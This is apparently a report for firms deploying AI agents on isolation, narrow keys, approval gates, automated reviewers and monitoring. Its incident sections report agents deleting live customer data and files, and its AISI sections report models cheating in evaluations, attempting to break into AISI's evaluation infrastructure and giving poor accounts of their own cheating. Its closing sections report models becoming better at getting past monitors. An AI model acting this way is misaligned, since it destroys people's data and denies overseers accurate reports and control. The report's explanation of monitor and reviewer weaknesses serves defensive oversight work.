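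Deployers face the same problem with any large service. A firm might approve github.com so that its agent can download code, but the agent can upload code there too. The built-in proxy allows or blocks traffic based on the address that the command gives and doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that some programs could reach addresses outside the list. A firm that needs a stricter limit can run a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but then it has to manage the extra security certificates.

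Another solution is to check what the agent is doing as well as the address it contacts. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic sends all of the agent's exchanges with code repositories through a proxy that checks the access token, the branch and the destination. The proxy can block an upload to the wrong repository even if the right one is on the same domain.

In the Cowork case, Anthropic's own network proxy failed, but the standard virtual-machine software did not. Other code written by Anthropic also had flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three cases in which Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user agrees. Deployers should therefore use established isolation software where they can, and concentrate their testing on whatever they add.

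### Keeping keys away from the agent

An agent can't leak a key that never enters its environment. Keys often get there by accident, because programs inherit settings from the command line that started them. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, written for an open-source software project, therefore first has the developer start the agent without these inherited keys. The agent can still read passwords stored in project files.

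If the agent still needs to use a service that requires a key, *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends a proxy outside the boundary that adds the key to each request, as in Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. For programs that expect to find a key, Claude Code's sandbox can supply a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real key only in requests to approved addresses. For keys stored in files, this works on Linux but not on macOS, where the sandbox blocks access to the file instead.

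Hiding a key protects it from theft but doesn't reduce what the agent can do with it. If the proxy adds a key that permits deletion, the agent can still delete things. The key has to permit only what the agent needs to do, and different agents need different keys. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that shares a poorly divided environment with agents for billing and refunds. An attacker who compromises one component of the support agent can reach the other two agents and manipulate payments.

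### Deleted data at firms using someone else's model

An incident in April 2026 shows the damage an agent can do with a single broad access token. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, citing PocketOS's chief executive, Jer Crane, reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated part of the company's data. The volume held live customer data, and the incident took nine seconds.

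PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in its Railway account. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. Cursor's written instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive Git commands unless the user asked. The deletion was a request to Railway, not a Git command, so the rule didn't strictly cover it, and nothing outside the model enforced the rule anyway.

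Railway later recovered all the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also offers tokens limited to one project or one environment. A token limited to the test environment could not have deleted the live data. Crane says Railway gave no warning of how much the token allowed, and Abdelwahab accepts that the right choice wasn't obvious.

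The most important missing limit was on what the token could do, but other limits could have helped. If the agent had been able to open only the files for its task, it probably wouldn't have found the token. A list of approved network addresses would have helped only if it left out Railway's, which an agent maintaining a test environment there may well need. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests.

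A second case, from September 2026, is less well documented. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to a type of link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. If that is right, the missing safeguard was a limit on which files the agent could change. Software that enforces such a limit has to follow each link to the real folder before allowing a change, a precaution that Anthropic says it needed for Cowork. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, so Windows users have to run the agent in a Linux environment, a container or a virtual machine to get this protection.

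### What the firm's security software can no longer see

Cowork's virtual machine shuts out the firm's own security software, so administrators can only read event logs afterwards. If planted instructions lead an agent to send data out through a tool it is allowed to use, the log records only a successful, authorised call.

A deployer that builds its own virtual machine can avoid some of this loss by installing monitoring software inside it. The deployer can also record all traffic at the proxy, although the proxy can log only the destination of encrypted traffic unless it decrypts the contents.

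### What a deployer can set up alone

None of these measures requires access to the model's weights. Most require the deployer to control the machine, the network or the accounts. Others are available only if the company that makes the agent, or the service that holds the data, has built them.

| Measure | Can the deployer set it up alone? |
|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine around the whole agent | Yes, if the agent runs on machines the deployer controls |
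| List of approved network addresses | Yes, with a firewall or proxy outside the agent |
| Narrow keys, and a proxy that adds them | Mostly, but the service has to offer narrow keys |
| Backups that the agent's keys can't delete | Yes, with a copy under a separate account |
| Sandbox around each command | Only in its own agent software or a product with this feature |
| Boundaries inside a finished product such as Cowork | No, although it can restrict folders and connectors |
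| Delay before a deletion takes effect | No, unless the deployer runs the service that holds the data |

Claude Code includes a sandbox, but it is off by default. Even when a user turns it on, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing, and can ask to retry a blocked command outside it. An administrator can enforce the sandbox by requiring it for everyone, making Claude Code refuse to start without it, and forbidding such retries.

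Users may still be able to loosen some sandbox restrictions. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that they can't override a central ban on what the agent's file tools may open, but can widen what sandboxed commands may read. Anthropic offers administrators a setting that stops users from widening this read access, and a similar one for network addresses.

The built-in sandbox is the only form of isolation that Claude Code can enforce itself, according to Anthropic's comparison of the options. A firm can give its developers a container, but they can still run Claude Code outside it. To prevent that, the firm has to use device management to control where people can install the program.

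Responsibility also depends on where the agent runs. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic supplies the virtual machine and the network limits, and keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox. An organisation that runs those sessions on its own servers controls all three protections but has to build them itself. In both cases, the prompts and the files that Claude reads go to the model's provider, because a sandbox doesn't change what the model receives.

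## Approval of actions before they run

An agent whose job is to pay suppliers can pay the wrong one even when its tools, accounts and network access are limited. An approval gate lets a person or a model stop some of these mistakes before the payment goes out.

### People approve almost everything

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes for whole tasks.

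Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. Software doesn't get tired, yet it can approve an even higher share of requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approved 99.1% of the requests it received.

The steps users take to avoid permission requests are better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests as they pile up. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners,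 argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so tools shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

Many requests also give people little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

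A plan gives the user more information than a typical approval request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on one line. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two rejection rates, although users can also reject a plan because they want the work done differently.

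### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, on the same commands.

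| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check, because they stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. The share of dangerous commands they blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

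*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that, if attention declines like this, asking the user about more actions can make approval less effective. Suppose a filter sends the user only 60% of dangerous actions but keeps requests rare enough that the user blocks 17% of the dangerous actions they see. The user then stops about 10% of all dangerous actions. A user who is asked about every action and blocks only 5% of the dangerous ones stops about half as many.

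The staged setting limits how far the results apply to real work. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic, which sells auto mode, didn't report how many harmless commands the mode blocked in this experiment.

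People did much better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven.

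The participants had far fewer requests to review than many developers do, and each request described the action in plain language. The overreach was also milder, and sometimes welcome. In this group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old timesheet.

In a second group, a model approved the routine actions and referred ten others to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach. A third group wrote rules in advance but chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment, so the comparison with this group is weaker.

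Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### How an automated reviewer handles an action

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the company's current documentation describe how it works:

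1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or administrator has set. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule refers it to a person, and a narrow allow rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
2. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. Version control lets the user inspect those edits later.
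3. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which is a separate model. Its first pass is a quick yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
4. If the first pass flags the action, a second pass examines the same information again, this time reasoning before it answers. It can uphold the block or clear the action.
5. If the block stands, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule that applied. Its instructions are to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.
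6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run with nobody to ask, the action stays blocked.

Claude Code also blocks an action if the reviewer fails to return a verdict.

Because the agent can try something else after a denial, a false block usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task. Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer checked the other 720. It denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and three actions required a person.

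### What the reviewer reads

Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't normally read the agent's explanations or the results of those calls.

Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. Planted instructions enter through tool results, so a reviewer that never reads those results can't follow the instructions. The reviewer can often judge an action without the tool results, since sending passwords to an unknown address looks wrong whatever prompted it.

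Anthropic tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. It became worse at catching overreach when it also read explanations and tool results. When it read only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that a reviewer without tool results often can't tell where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 4127, for example, the job's owner may appear only in an earlier tool result. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on job cancellations that the user hadn't authorised. Even when the request stated which jobs the agent could cancel, reviewers missed 60% of these cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Codex's reviewer does read shortened tool results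 and can look up further information.

Someone reviewing the email assistant's payments would have the same difficulty with an account number, so a permission rule based on where the number came from is more reliable there.

### Errors at each stage

Anthropic measured the reviewer's errors after the first pass and after both passes:

| Test set | Type of error | First pass | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
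| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass examines only actions that the first has flagged, so it can remove blocks but can't add any. It cleared about 810 of the 850 false blocks, but it also missed five or six more of the 52 cases of overreach. If overreach is rare, most of the remaining blocks may still be mistaken.

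The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. The reviewer in these tests was Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the current default is Claude Sonnet 5.

Counts of blocked actions are hard to interpret without checking whether the blocks were right. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of session records at the software company Gusto included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But if the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, and its errors were independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 calls would include a denial even if every call were harmless.

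Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode against synthetic attacks. The reviewer missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Both figures combine attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and others that it had withheld.

On the withheld set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original's miss rate on that set was also 12%, the improved reviewer's would be about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The tests are weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted.

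### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, when one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

A reviewer can often tell from the command alone that an action is dangerous, but whether the user consented to it depends on what they meant. If an employee tells the email assistant to "sort out the Northgate invoice", the reviewer can see that a proposed transfer would move money, but it has to infer whether the employee wanted the invoice paid.

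Under Anthropic's rules, users can clear a block only by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and their approval normally covers only one action. The reviewer still sometimes accepts vaguer wording. When Anthropic described the problem, it had found no change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed it without doing more harm than good.

Misses are much more common when requests are deliberately vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs, that didn't make clear what the agent could touch. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. One reason was that 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which skip review. Of the actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked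 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Yang and colleagues repeated these tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, a coding agent that also has an auto mode. They then added a statement of scope to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. One statement allowed the agent to delete only files in a particular environment that belonged to a named person and project.

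| Product | Misses: original request → scope stated | False blocks: original request → scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

In 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. The original miss rates therefore reflect missing instructions more than poor judgement. They also can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged a different agent's actions.

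Stating the scope also helped the agents. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with these statements, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. But the researchers took the statements from the benchmark's answers, and real users may write less complete ones.

A reviewer may allow an action even if it detects a lack of consent. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer gave 30 medium-risk unauthorised actions a low score for authorisation but approved 16 of them. Its explanations for 15 of the 16 mentioned that the action was reversible, small or limited in scope.

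### What a deployer can configure

Auto mode is Anthropic's product, but deployers can write much of its policy. Anthropic says most organisations only need to describe, in ordinary prose, which code repositories, web domains and storage they trust. The reviewer treats everything else as external.

Deployers can also edit three lists of rules: actions to always block, actions to block unless the user clearly asks for them, and exceptions to that second list. A developer's personal exception can override an organisation's rule in the second list. For anything that must never happen, an administrator should set a deny rule in the central settings, which applies before the reviewer sees the action. A new list replaces Anthropic's built-in rules unless the deployer explicitly keeps them, so careless editing can weaken protection.

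An ask rule requires a person's approval for chosen actions, even in auto mode. However, it matches the text of a command, so a rule for `git push` misses the same command if an option comes before the word "push". A deployer can catch such commands with a small program that inspects the full command.

Deployers can send nearly all shell commands to the reviewer, including those an allow rule would have approved. They can choose the model that Claude Code uses for its own review requests, although Anthropic's servers now review many sessions instead. They can't change the limits of three and 20 blocks, or the instructions for interpreting the user's consent.

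### Rebuilding the reviewer with another model

A deployer that runs its own agent software can build a similar reviewer around a hosted model, because it already has the user's messages and the proposed tool calls. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, was building one but dropped it when auto mode came out. Vorwerck describes a prototype that sent each action to a small model, which approved about 90% of actions and referred sensitive ones to a person through Slack.

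Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* describes much the same two-pass design. It runs on whichever model the user has configured, including a self-hosted one. The first pass takes about 0.3 seconds, and a review that needs both passes takes three to five seconds. For outside tools, the reviewer normally sees only the tool's name and blocks most calls unless a rule allows them. An email assistant that relied on such tools would therefore need either narrow allow rules or changes that let the reviewer see a payment's recipient and amount.

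OpenAI has published the code for Codex's reviewer. In the company's own tests, it caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach.

There is little independent evidence on rebuilt reviewers. Yang and colleagues rebuilt Qwen Code's review procedure and ran it with nine models on 227 recorded actions. With the original requests, the models missed between 29% and 87% of unauthorised actions. The set-up that best separated authorised from unauthorised actions missed 29% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones. Stating the scope in the request cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool results cut it to 2%. A deployer may therefore gain more by making requests clearer and giving the reviewer better information than by changing the model.

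OpenAI found in its own tests that more powerful models were better reviewers, but Yang and colleagues found no consistent benefit. With a stronger reviewing model, Codex allowed 82 of 84 unauthorised actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code allowed 26 of 35, up from 25. Replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the number Claude Code allowed from ten to one of 24, but only because Opus 5.5 refused to answer any second-pass requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23. A deployer that changes the reviewing model should therefore test it on authorised actions as well as unauthorised ones.

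*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing any text. The main tests used 23 rules about dangerous actions. Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, one model, Jev 1.14, caught 89.3% of the dangers. It also interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions, because every action had to pass all 23 rules and each rule had a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%.

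Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover raised Jev's recall to 98.2% and cut interruptions to 4.8%. A typical check took 0.12 seconds and cost less than a twentieth of a cent. Recall rose and interruptions fell for 22 of the 23 models in this comparison.

These results are promising for recognising danger, but they don't show whether models can judge if the user consented, because the models in the main tests never saw the user's request. The tool calls were synthetic and labelled by other models, and the added examples matched the labelling rulebook more closely than the short definitions did. Beno works for a company that is adding such a reviewer to its product.

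### Actions to keep for a person

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action when working on live systems. At the healthcare technology company Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

The email firm could use ordinary code to require a person's approval only for certain payments, such as those above a set amount or to a new account. Each approval request should show the supplier's name, the amount, and the proposed account number beside the one on file. An employee who receives two such requests a day is more likely to notice a wrong account number than one who must also approve every mailbox search.

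## Monitoring an agent's work for signs of trouble

An employee who approves a payment sees only that payment. Suppose the email assistant reads a message with a new account number for Northgate Paper, updates the supplier record in the morning and pays an invoice in the afternoon. The payment matches the account on file because the assistant changed the file that morning. A monitor that reads the whole day's record sees both the update and the payment.

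*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) used two collections of agent records. Some records contained scheming, meaning that an agent covertly worked against the people it was supposed to serve. The scheming was more often spread over several steps in the collection with more open-ended tasks. Checking one action at a time is poorly suited to detecting scheming that is spread out in this way.

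The disadvantage is that a monitor, unlike an approval gate, usually reviews actions after they have happened. It might detect the false account number too late to stop the first payment but in time to stop the second.

### From a log to a response

Monitoring takes five steps:

1. Software outside the agent logs each request, tool call, tool result and reply.
2. A monitor, usually a language model with written instructions, scores each record for suspicion.
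3. The software ranks the records, with those most worth reading at the top.
4. People read down the list until their time runs out.
5. If they find harm, they halt the agent, revoke its access and undo what they can.

In the study of scheming, the monitor reasoned about each record before scoring it from 1 to 10. This scale worked significantly better than a yes-or-no verdict when the researchers allowed few false alarms. If the monitor refused or gave no usable score, the researchers entered a 5. A firm that reads only records with a score of 8 or more would never see the records that the monitor failed to score, so it should score them again or send them to a person.

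*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order in which people review an agent's records should depend on how suspicious each record is, its possible impact, the effort needed to review it and whether the reviewer can still do anything about it. For example, a doubtful $20,000 payment that the bank can recall until this evening should come before an almost certainly wrong email that went out yesterday. The evidence for this approach is weaker than the argument. In a test on wrong answers from language models, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value, which includes the other factors, performed almost equally on one measure with a 20% review budget. Ranking by review value did better on another measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

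The last step also needs preparation. When OpenAI's monitoring blocks a conversation, the company tells customers to stop sending actions for it, avoid retrying the blocked work automatically, keep the tool records and have somebody compare the agent's actions with the intended work. An alert that reports a successful block doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped, and the block doesn't undo anything the agent has already done. The email firm can be more confident that the assistant has stopped if it revokes the assistant's mail and payment credentials. The firm then has to restore Northgate's old account number and call the bank.

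### How many harmful records a team finds

Suppose the assistant completes 2,000 tasks a week, and ten of them (0.5%) involve something harmful. The team has ten hours a week for review and needs ten minutes per record, so it can read 60.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) gives error rates for monitors that the firm might use. In each monitor, a language model labels the actions it examines as benign, suspicious or malicious, and one malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the whole record. A gated version used rules to decide when an audit was worthwhile and called the model about twice per run, compared with about eight times for the ungated version. The first three rows of the table come from the paper's tests on the OpenAgentSafety benchmark, and the others apply those rates to the firm's 2,000 tasks.

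| | Ungated auditor | Gated auditor, after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Harmless records flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Tokens used per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
| Records flagged in a week | 243 | 125 |
| Time to read them all | 40 hours | 21 hours |
| Harmful records found in 60 reviews | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The last row assumes that the team reads flagged records in random order. If *r* is the recall, *B* the number of records the team can read and *F* the number flagged, then as long as *B* is no larger than *F*,

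share of harmful records found = *r* × *B* / *F*

The gated auditor has lower recall, but the team finds more harm with it because they waste less time on false alarms. The ungated auditor is better only if the team can read about 217 records a week, which would take 36 hours. Without a monitor, a random sample of 60 records would contain 0.3 harmful ones on average. Ranking harmful records nearer the top would improve the results for both auditors.

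The gated auditor reached these results only after a language model adjusted its rules and audit instructions. Before that, it caught 37.0% of the harmful records and flagged 13.2% of the harmless ones. At those rates, the firm's team would find fewer than one harmful record a week. A firm that adopts such a gate should therefore test it on its own records first.

Reviewing a record may also take longer than ten minutes. In the more open-ended collection from the study of scheming, the median record had about 21,800 tokens, which would take an hour or more to read. Ten minutes is realistic for long records only if the monitor identifies the actions that led it to flag the record.

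False alarms also add up when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one alarm over ten checks (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*).

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents sends far fewer cases to people. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of records in five months and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day. Many of these came from OpenAI's deliberate tests of the system. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is an easy test because employees report only what they notice, so the miss rate remains unknown.

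### What a monitor can read

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models that others have trained. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four sources of evidence: an agent's actions, its communication with other agents, its written reasoning and its internal activations. The table adds the agent's messages to users and compares what deployers could get in late 2026.

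| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | What the agent did | The purpose may be unclear | Any deployer that runs its own agent software |
| Messages to users and other agents | What the agent reported or passed on | The account may be false or incomplete | The same deployers |
| Written reasoning | Plans, and options the agent rejected | The relevant step may be missing | In full with open weights, otherwise at most a summary |
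| Activations | Signs of a problem, sometimes before any text appears | Somebody has to train a probe and set its threshold | Only deployers that run open weights |

Monitoring an agent's actions is enough to catch plainly incriminating ones, such as deleting a backup that nobody mentioned, but it is less useful when the harm depends on the reason for an action. In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a report for AISI based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues therefore describe monitoring actions alone as a minimum. They consider the agent's written reasoning the most informative source at present. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several organisations, also recommends reading it, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may not last.

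Deployers of hosted models mostly can't see the model's full reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries of the model's thoughts that customers can request, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar ones. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a deployer can't check them against the original. A Claude model may also skip reasoning on a simple request, which leaves nothing to summarise.

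Deployers can't reliably fill this gap by telling the model to explain itself in its answer, because some Claude models may refuse such requests. Some models write short progress updates between tool calls, and Anthropic is testing a feature that returns them as readable text. These updates can help a reviewer follow a long task, but they are the agent's own account of its work.

### AISI's cheating monitor

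AISI's experience suggests how far someone who didn't train the model can trust each source. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated environment, while staying within a set scope and following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts going outside the scope or breaking the rules to reach the goal as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

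The monitor is a language model that reads the full record, including any of the agent's reasoning that AISI has. It labels both the whole record and the individual actions in it. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated its miss rate on examples of cheating they had identified by hand. Because it may still miss some cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. For published results on what models can do, staff also review the records.

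Every model in the analysis attempted to cheat in some runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't the target. Cheating didn't clearly rise or fall with capability, so a deployer can't assume that a newer model needs less monitoring.

One run set off a security alert. A configuration error had made the test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. This is a good reason to keep ordinary security alerts on networks and accounts alongside a monitor that reads records.

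The models' own accounts were poor evidence. When AISI asked the models about their attempts to cheat, they didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The email firm therefore shouldn't close an investigation just because the assistant gives a reassuring answer.

The models' reasoning was more useful but had large gaps. Models often cheated without reasoning about it, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question because it decides how much to write. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it lacked full access to their reasoning, so even a government institute has to monitor these models mainly through their actions.

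In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's response. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and introduced monitoring while tests run, because reading records afterwards wasn't enough for the riskiest ones. A deployer whose agent can email strangers or move money has the same reason to monitor it live.

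### Probes for open-weight models

A deployer that runs an open-weight model can monitor the model's activations as it works. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free library that reads activations inside the software that serves live traffic, which most research tools weren't built to do. The deployer uses a configuration file to choose which layers and token positions to read and which probe receives the activations. The probe can run in line with the model, where it can stop a request before the next token, or alongside it, where it adds no delay to the response. The deployer also decides whether a request goes ahead if an in-line probe takes too long.

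*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that probes often detect problems earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text. Probes can also follow long tasks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) used a language model to label chunks of long agent records, then used the labels to train small monitors that run while the agent generates text. The paper covers users who direct an agent towards cyberattacks, and does not establish how well such monitors would work on a model trying to avoid them.

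Gao argues that a model's activations in principle add no information for a monitor that already has everything the model received, because the model computes its activations from that input. An ideal monitor could work out from the input anything the activations would show. Real monitors are far from ideal, and a small text classifier might need far more data or computation to learn what a probe easily detects in the activations. A probe's practical value therefore depends on whether it catches more than a good text monitor at the same false-alarm rate.

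Gao's tests show why that question has to include the false-alarm rate. In one, a probe read the activations of a small Qwen model just after it had received a planted instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry the instruction out. The probe had a high AUROC of 0.92. This common measure is the chance that a random harmful case ranks above a random harmless one. But with the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once in ten attempts.

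False-alarm rates also changed between data sets. Two related monitors, with thresholds set to give 10% false alarms, gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. The test was small, and its 38 harmful cases fell just short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. Results were better on two other tasks, one of which was recognising high-stakes requests. Monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64% and 72% of the relevant cases at the 5% setting.

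Part of the difficulty is that a strict threshold needs many harmless examples. If a deployer wants to be 95% confident that false alarms will affect no more than a share *α* of harmless tasks, the minimum number of independent harmless tasks is

*m* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *α*)

This gives a minimum of 59 tasks for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 tasks, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold. The same minimum applies to a score from a text monitor. Meeting the minimum does not show how many harmful tasks the monitor will catch, and the calculation assumes that future tasks will resemble those in the sample.

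### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

Taylor and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that oversight depends on features of current models that are likely to erode, such as reasoning in readable text. They judged that newer methods, including those that read activations, weren't yet mature enough to compensate.

In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that recent models could solve harder problems without visible reasoning, had more control over what their reasoning disclosed, and, in simulated tests, more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Some of these changes came faster than the institute had expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

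If a hosted model's reasoning becomes less informative, the deployer loses less than the developer, because the deployer never had access to the raw reasoning. But the deployer relies more heavily on monitoring the model's actions, and on the developer's monitoring, which does use the reasoning. A control protocol is a set procedure for using a model safely even if nobody trusts it. A deployer could run one around a model it didn't train, but the experts AISI interviewed disagree about whether monitoring and controlling actions will be enough to prevent harm.

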